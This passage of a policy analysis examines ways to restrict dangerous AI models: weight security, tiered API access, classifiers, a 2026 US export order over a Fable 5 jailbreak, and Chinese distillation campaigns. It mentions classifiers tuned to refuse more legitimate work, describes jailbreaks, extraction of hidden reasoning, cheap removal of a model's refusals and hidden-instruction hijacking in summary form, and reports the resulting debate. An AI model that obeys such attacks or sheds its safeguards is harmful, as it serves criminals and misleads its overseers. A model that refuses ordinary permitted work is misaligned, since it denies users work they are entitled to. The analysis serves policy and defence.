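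Copyright enforcement gives better evidence about how users react. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) examines court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other piracy sites and did not use legal services more. When they blocked 53 sites in 2014, piracy fell and affected users used legal subscription services 7 to 12 per cent more. Removing a model from Hugging Face alone might therefore achieve little, while removing it from all the well-known hosts at once could shift many users to permitted models.

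Files for 3D-printed guns resemble weights more closely, because they too give the holder an ability. In May 2013 a Texas group, Defense Distributed, posted the plans for a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had them taken down, and copies stayed available on The Pirate Bay. Printed guns remained rare for years, but police in 20 US cities recovered more than 325 in 2024, up from about 30 in 2020, according to Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws. That is still a tiny share of the guns American police recover, partly because ordinary guns are so easy to get. A criminal who wants a banned AI capability may have no easy alternative to the restricted weights.

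The most important factor in each comparison is whether one surviving copy defeats the purpose of removal. Removing abuse images helps even if copies survive, because each removal spares the victim some further harm. Film studios also gain whenever one more person pays. Removing weights from the main hosts could likewise prevent some fraud and hacking, but a group trying to make a pandemic weapon needs only one usable copy and the chips to run it.

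Removing weights from hosting sites can help delay access, especially for very large models and when the host acts before many people have downloaded the file. To prevent access permanently, the government would also have to find private copies, which hosting sites cannot do.

### Moving users out of sight

A ban might also make misuse harder to detect. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in an April 2026 paper, *The Open Weight Paradox*, that people who lose legal access will turn to unofficial tools, offshore providers and illegal suppliers. Some of their activity would then move from services that are at least partly auditable to places with hardly any oversight. According to a Tech Policy Press article on export controls, broader restrictions may also leave governments knowing less about where models go.

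Gomes supports the argument with a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent had evidence or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. He also cites a smuggling network that moved restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million in about eight months. These cases show that people evade restrictions when the prohibited product is useful, but not how many would look for a banned model if permitted ones were nearly as good, or how many of those people would be dangerous.

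A ban makes the government lose information only about people who used a monitored service and then moved elsewhere. It already could not monitor people who ran the model on private machines. A criminal who leaves a monitored service may also lose speed or reliability.

Gomes accepts much of the reply. If a government combines restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, he expects more activity to stay where auditors can see it, though people determined to evade oversight would still leave. He prefers to leave weights open and build controls into the chips that run them. A regulator could reduce the problem by offering legitimate users a permitted alternative on the day it removes a model. That would be harder in countries with few AI chips, where a foreign online service may not be an acceptable substitute for a model that a hospital runs itself.

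### Preventing theft

Removing weights works poorly once copies have spread, so a developer can often do more by keeping the weights from leaving its systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates weight security as technically possible but in need of significant work.

To keep out criminals, a company has to store the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limit how many employees can access the weights, and watch for insiders who might sell them. It can also limit how fast data leaves those systems, because a model's answers are small compared with the model itself. At 10 megabits per second, copying a file the size of Kimi K3 would take two weeks, which gives security staff time to notice.

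Spy agencies can do much more than criminals. They can recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out five levels of security. The third is meant to stop organised criminals and the fifth to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies to do so. Building models that run only on particular hardware would make stolen weights useless elsewhere, but Barnett and colleagues put this idea in their lowest category of readiness.

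A policy meant only to delay criminals' access to a model may still work after a state steals the weights, because a government has little reason to share them with criminals. But the government could lose control of its copy. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and within weeks North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. To deny access permanently, a company would have to protect the weights, including backups of models it had stopped selling years earlier, from both criminals and states for as long as the capability stayed dangerous.

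## Controlling who uses a model through an API

A provider that keeps its weights secure still has to decide who can use the model and for what. A government could require every company that hosts a dangerous model to check users' identities, monitor their requests, and cut off those who misuse the model. Much of the public evidence on such controls comes from Anthropic, which published several detailed accounts in 2026. Anthropic benefits if people believe that closed models are safe and that Chinese competitors copy them, and outsiders cannot check most of its figures.

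### Identity checks and lists

Before opening an account, a provider can ask for a passport, a company registration or a payment card in the customer's name. Anthropic asks some users for proof of identity later. Its systems can require this when they detect signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

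Such checks establish who opened an account, which may not be the person using it. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's passport would not have identified that customer.

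Once a provider knows a customer's name, it can check the name against government lists, such as the Treasury's list of sanctioned people and firms, with whom American companies may not do business. This takes little effort, but it only catches customers whom the government has already identified and who use their own names. Anthropic found that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, was reselling access to American models through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. To catch that, a provider has to investigate who owns its customers.

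### Extra access for vetted users

A provider can also offer the same model in different tiers. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. The general public can use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against hacking. If it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to trusted partners in the Project Glasswing programme, who use it to find and fix software flaws.

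The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose products many other organisations rely on. A security engineer at one of these companies can therefore get help that Fable 5 would refuse to give an unknown user. The government also helps decide who gets access. Since June it has approved a set of American organisations for Mythos 5, and at the end of that month Anthropic said it was working with officials to readmit the programme's other partners, including foreign ones.

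Tiered access lets a provider monitor a few hundred organisations closely instead of monitoring every user lightly. It also favours large companies with the staff to apply, while a small hospital's security team may have to use the public version. Each new partner adds employees who could misuse their access or have their passwords stolen.

So far, malicious users seem not to have gained access to the dangerous tier of models. Only one misuse case in Anthropic's September report, an attempt at distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months covered, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

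The argument for tiers may be even stronger in biology. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Its biology filter let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic eventually banned the researchers' accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. It concluded that no filter can distinguish a drug developer from a weapons developer when both need the same expert help, and that it can safely offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

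### Monitoring, suspension and reporting

The public tier depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past a classifier still produces nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which meant refusing more legitimate work.

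Other misuse is visible only across many conversations, because someone might split an attack into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. To look for such patterns, a provider has to store what people write. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, even though doing so hurts its relations with them. A hospital that is not allowed to leave patient records with an outside company for a month has another reason to run an open-weight model itself.

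A provider can suspend an account when it finds misuse, but this achieves little if the user can open another. Just Security reports that after Anthropic banned accounts in one group of distillation campaigns, new ones replaced them within hours. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban those accounts together.

Providers can also report misuse to the authorities. In June, Anthropic promised the US government that it would tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. A mandatory system would need rules on what to report, as banks have for suspicious payments. Without them, providers might report every security researcher out of caution, or fail to report anyone through carelessness.

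Finally, providers have to warn each other. Anthropic found a Chinese studio running more than 20 dating apps with over 4,700 invented personalities, which together talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no single provider saw the whole scheme. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies. If a government made providers honour each other's bans, it would also need a quick appeals process, because one company's mistake could shut a person out of every leading model.

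### What it takes to screen a billion people

Even a very accurate detector wrongly flags many people when almost everyone it examines is innocent. Suppose a billion people use AI models and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag about a million people, of whom 990 are malicious, and miss the other ten malicious users.

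If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged person, reviewing them all would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 100 people. A large AI company could afford that. But new users keep joining, and a harmless user may later become harmful. If the provider repeated the scan every month, it would need almost 1,200 reviewers. It would also wrongly flag nearly 12 million users a year if the errors fell on different people each time.

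For each malicious user they found, the reviewers would read the conversations of about a thousand innocent people, some of whom had asked about an illness, a divorce or a crime committed against them. The provider could avoid reading private conversations by suspending everyone the detector flagged, but then a million people would lose access. Security staff and biologists would probably suffer most, since their ordinary questions look the most suspicious.

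A second test as good as the first would leave 980 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones flagged if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would usually be related, however. For example, both tests would flag someone who breaks into clients' networks for a living with the clients' permission.

Screening fewer people helps more. Suppose the provider refused hacking help to anyone who hadn't applied for it, and a million people applied, including all 1,000 malicious users. The original detector would then flag 990 malicious applicants and only about 1,000 innocent ones. This is a good argument for tiered access, although it assumes that users can't get around the filters on the public version.

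The detector's failure to catch those ten people is a minor problem if the aim is to reduce fraud or delay most attackers, but a serious one for a government that wants to deny everyone the means to start a pandemic.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government restricted API access by nationality for the first time. Anthropic had released two models, including Fable 5, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, and security researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which set off a 24-hour scramble in the administration.

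On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone within hours.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order by allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) comments that rules of this kind turn AI companies into gatekeepers, which must judge their users' intentions for the government while also trying to sell to them. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained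 access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. The government's version comes mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. In this version, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

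Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its statement on 12 June, it said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later acknowledged that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But it tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is older and smaller, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an American order could not have withdrawn.

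On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak, because it named the models that could do the same thing. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and Rasser noted in late July that the technical details were still unclear. The government may also have had other reasons. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. Others suspected retaliation, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

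Hoefer thinks the dispute also reflects two different standards for restricting a model. The government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available. Anthropic was relying on the first standard, which suits a policy of delay because withdrawing one model gains no time if several others have the same capability. The second appeals to a government that fears irreversible harm and does not want to wait for proof, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

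Anthropic settled the matter by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts legitimate users' ordinary coding and debugging more often.

Critics saw lost trust as a greater harm. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promoted it as a model without borders. Z.AI must have trained the model well before the order, but the order gave the company a selling point. They also write that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American companies are foreign-born and that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. This overstates the problem, since the order did not cover citizens or permanent residents, but the order could still have excluded people Anthropic needed to repair the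 safeguards.

The episode shows how quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model. To exclude only foreigners, Anthropic would have had to hold proof of nationality for every user, and those records would be valuable to thieves. Nationality is also a poor guide to misuse, since a French hospital would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

### Whether remote use is an export

BIS gave the order in one of its confidential letters to individual companies. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, notes that these letters usually restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter nevertheless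 applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military intelligence use the models would serve.

The central legal question is whether a person who sends a model a request and receives an answer has received an export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The government's theory therefore depends on what "release" means.

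BIS's earlier statements count against treating API access as a release of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but never its weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release.

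The government's best reply may be that access gives away some of the technology gradually if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to object code, which the rules expressly exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The distillation campaigns of 2026 make the government's worry more credible, but they do not clearly make access a release, because a distilled model imitates the original's abilities without revealing its weights.

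Rozenshtein considers two other theories. The government could control the weights themselves, which fits the law well but would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Or it could treat certain answers as controlled technology, such as those containing information necessary to develop hacking software. To justify a ban on all foreign use, it would then have to show that the company's filters could not stop those answers. The letter named the two models but did not single out any kind of answer.

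A more direct solution is the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that current law does not clearly cover such use. If the bill became law, BIS would have a stronger legal basis for restricting access from abroad, but it would still have to decide which models to control.

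The courts have not settled the matter either. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June in a federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, confirms that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The government never gave up its theory, and Lutnick's letter easing the order still referred to deemed exports. BIS could therefore send a similar letter to another company, which would have to obey or challenge it within hours.

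### How API access feeds rival models

Someone with API access to a model can train a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation, and then release the new model's weights. The most valuable material for this is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the new model how to reach a result. Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor secretly distils their models in breach of their terms.

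Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

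In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and given totals for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
|---|---|---|---|
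| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the campaign's peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

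The totals cover different periods, so they are not a fair ranking of the developers. Some of the exchanges also served other purposes. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

The campaigns were hard to stop partly because they spread their requests across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but this was fewer than 860 per account, a volume that a busy company's software could also produce. Resellers mixed this traffic with requests from ordinary customers. A provider that looks at one account at a time may see nothing unusual, so it must compare accounts to find shared payment details, timing or wording.

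Z.AI's campaign is the most relevant to misuse because it led to an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. According to Anthropic, Z.AI wrote a set of hacking challenges before releasing GLM-5.3 and tried to collect Fable's solutions, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Z.AI's employees then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered their safeguards weaker. They used the other company's model to solve the challenges and Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. If this account is right, the weakest-link rule applies to API providers too, and strict safeguards at one company are of limited use while another sells comparable help with weaker ones.

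On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency made similar accusations. They named six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and said Chinese firms had targeted models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

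### Responses to distillation

Anthropic has concentrated on making Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and a change introduced with Fable 5.1 makes it harder to trick the model into revealing the rest. Anthropic has also trained classifiers to recognise attempts at extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* that the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

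EconoTimes adds that the classifiers block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. A business whose software sends 10,000 harmless requests a day could still have up to ten of them blocked. Some developers also had to rewrite the software that connects their products to Claude.

Cutting a determined distiller's exchanges by 90 per cent may still leave it with plenty. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fall to about 15 million, nearly as many as the three developers in the February disclosure had combined. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that disclosure. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

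The White House took up the issue on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models. The administration promised to work with American companies to identify such campaigns. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo, argues that the government should also link its response to chip controls and add ways to hold the distillers accountable.

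A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would add penalties. It would have the government assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. It would also authorise sanctions and let the government put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), lists it as awaiting a vote in the full House.

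The bill would be cheap to carry out, at an estimated $35 million through 2031 according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) accepts that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably too weak to stop large state-backed distillation campaigns, but recommends changes to protect legitimate research. A student who trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers is also distilling it, and the law should treat her differently from a company like Alibaba.

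Penalties might deter a company that sells abroad or needs American chips. They would have less effect on a company that the government has already punished, such as Z.AI. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025, more than a year before the campaign that Anthropic describes. Penalties also would not take a distilled model out of circulation if the developer had already published its weights.

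### How much distillation shortens the lag

Anthropic argued in February that the rapid progress of the Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It also argued that these campaigns are a reason to keep chip controls, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. It has also found that a distilled model can improve at biology or hacking even if few of the exchanges it was trained on concern those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

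None of this shows how many months distillation saves. Exchange counts measure effort and provide little evidence of how much the distilled model improved. EconoTimes points out that the disclosures do not establish how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole, and that China has many researchers of its own. In a sample of papers from a leading AI conference in 2025, 41 per cent of authors worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that even the White House memorandum acknowledged that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities.

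Anthropic's October safeguards may eventually show whether distillation accounts for much of open-weight models' progress. If it does, open-weight models trained after the safeguards took effect should fall further behind, at least if other American companies adopt similar protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept the gap in cyber capabilities roughly where it was in November, but that doesn't settle the question because Moonshot could have collected its training material months earlier.

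Distillers also can't start until they have access to the model they want to copy. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. A provider that limits its strongest model to vetted users for six months delays the start of distillation by about six months, unless one of those users leaks access. This would give defenders a useful head start on rivals that depend on distillation, but it would not slow a foreign developer that can reach the same capability through its own research.

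## Responding to open-weight models released abroad

An American ban on publishing weights does not bind a company in Beijing. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, which it did. US officials had eleven days to decide what to do before anyone could download the weights.

### How capable Kimi K3 was

K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it came first in a ranking of coding models. Moonshot described K3 more modestly, saying that it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

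K3 was further behind at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. In one test they gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

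The testers also had K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times.

If K3's true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The assessment's ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, which could be below 1 per cent or as high as 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route in. The assessment therefore supports only the conclusion that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

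The gap between K3 and the American models was probably smaller for someone seeking to misuse them than these scores suggest. The testers measured the American models' full capabilities by switching off their system-level safeguards, which the public cannot do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### What Washington considered

The Trump administration had discussed most of its options a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans from 2025 that would have discouraged or prevented American companies from using Chinese models. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation blocked all of these plans. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and K3 revived the plans.

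On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" if Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open-weight models in general at the same time. Because its stated complaint was theft, a policy based on that complaint would not cover an equally dangerous model whose developer had copied nobody. Uren also cites two AI researchers and analysts, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains the performance of Moonshot's K3.

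The Entity List restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to listed firms. It does not restrict downloading the models those firms publish, so Axios overstates the legal effect of a listing when it describes it as effectively cutting off US access to a firm's models. Z.AI was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate a July break-in at Hugging Face, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Z.AI's models into their products. Listing Moonshot might lead some corporate lawyers to advise against using its models and make its next model harder to train, but it would not stop anyone who already has Moonshot's K3 from using it.

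Treasury sanctions would go further and bar Americans from doing business with Moonshot. This would affect large hosts because K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Under sanctions, an American company could not sign one. But someone who downloads the weights for private use signs no such agreement and pays nobody. Even if the Treasury tried to forbid the download, a court might decide that weights are informational materials, which the emergency powers act protects.

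The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No cloud company can honestly give that guarantee, so most would probably have dropped the models. The Commerce Department drafted rules under its powers over foreign information technology. Just Security explains that the department could use these powers to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. The department used them in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars.

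Rules for hosts come closest to reaching misusers, because few people have enough chips to run a model as large as K3 themselves. If American hosts drop K3, an opportunist who rented it from one of them may still find it on Moonshot's own service or at a host in a third country. A group with its own chips would be unaffected.

A procurement ban binds government agencies and, if Congress extends it, their contractors. It can keep a Chinese model away from military records or tax data, but it does not restrict criminals, who do not need federal contracts. A security warning is only advisory. In 2025, the NSA and the White House's cyber office considered issuing one to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. A warning might help a hospital choose its software, but misusers would also learn from a public warning about weak safeguards which model to download.

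### What the United States had adopted by December 2026

None of this had become a general ban by December 2026. The clearest binding measure, the annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025, predated K3. It required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems but did not restrict anyone else's use of them.

Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios that the White House's August framework for testing models "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3", because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. He said officials were still separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

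On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the report *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which makes the fullest official argument for doing more. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment.

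The chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and because no American open-weight model competes on price and performance. The chairmen also found that much of China's progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models, that the Chinese government deliberately promotes open weights to make other countries dependent, and that the risks grow as the models improve.

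Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the report, gives some of the evidence. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading model repository over the past year. Airbnb uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The maker of Cursor built its main model on one of Moonshot's. The public learned this only after an outside programmer noticed.

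DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company said it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. Six months would be troublesome for a delivery company, but removing equipment from thousands of radio masts takes much longer. Switching this quickly also requires a company to know where it uses Chinese models, and the chairmen reasonably doubt that every company does.

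The report's evidence on misuse is more worrying. Testers cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest model from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, for an estimated $4,400. The chairmen also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This suggests that criminals already find such models useful, but it does not show that the attacker would have failed without one. An American ban would have done little to stop an attacker outside the United States.

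The chairmen go too far when they write that Chinese models no longer trail the American frontier "safely" by six months in areas such as cybersecurity. They rely on a Chinese model from September matching an American one from April, a gap of five months, but Epoch AI estimated that the same Chinese model lagged by six to seven months. A lag remains, and whether it is safe depends on how quickly defenders can use it.

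The report makes twelve recommendations, several of which Smalley (2026) lists in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The government would support an American open-weight programme, set a standard for recording where models come from, and test Chinese models systematically. Companies would keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models inside a product. Chinese models would be off limits for federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, though Bot Mutiny adds that agencies could grant narrow waivers. The government would learn much more about who uses Chinese models in America, but these steps would not stop Moonshot from publishing its next model.

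### Dependence on China and misuse by anyone

Most of those recommendations respond to the fear that American companies will come to depend on suppliers who answer to the Chinese government. Misuse is a separate danger, because anyone in the world who can run the model can misuse it, even if no American company uses it.

Concerns about supply and misuse sometimes call for opposite measures. Because nobody can recall downloaded copies of K3, a company can keep running the model if Beijing later cuts off access, but so can anyone misusing it. An American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would free companies from relying on a Chinese supplier, but it would also give criminals a second model to choose from. A government that pays for such a programme should therefore require its models to pass the same pre-release tests it would want for a Chinese one.

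The security case for restrictions rests on evidence about both misuse and risks to legitimate users. The article in Just Security cites CAISI tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. This evidence is relevant to misuse, at least by people who would not bother to remove safeguards. Other evidence concerns risks to legitimate users, such as banks. Attackers can hijack Chinese models more easily than American ones by hiding instructions in text the model reads. The security company CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

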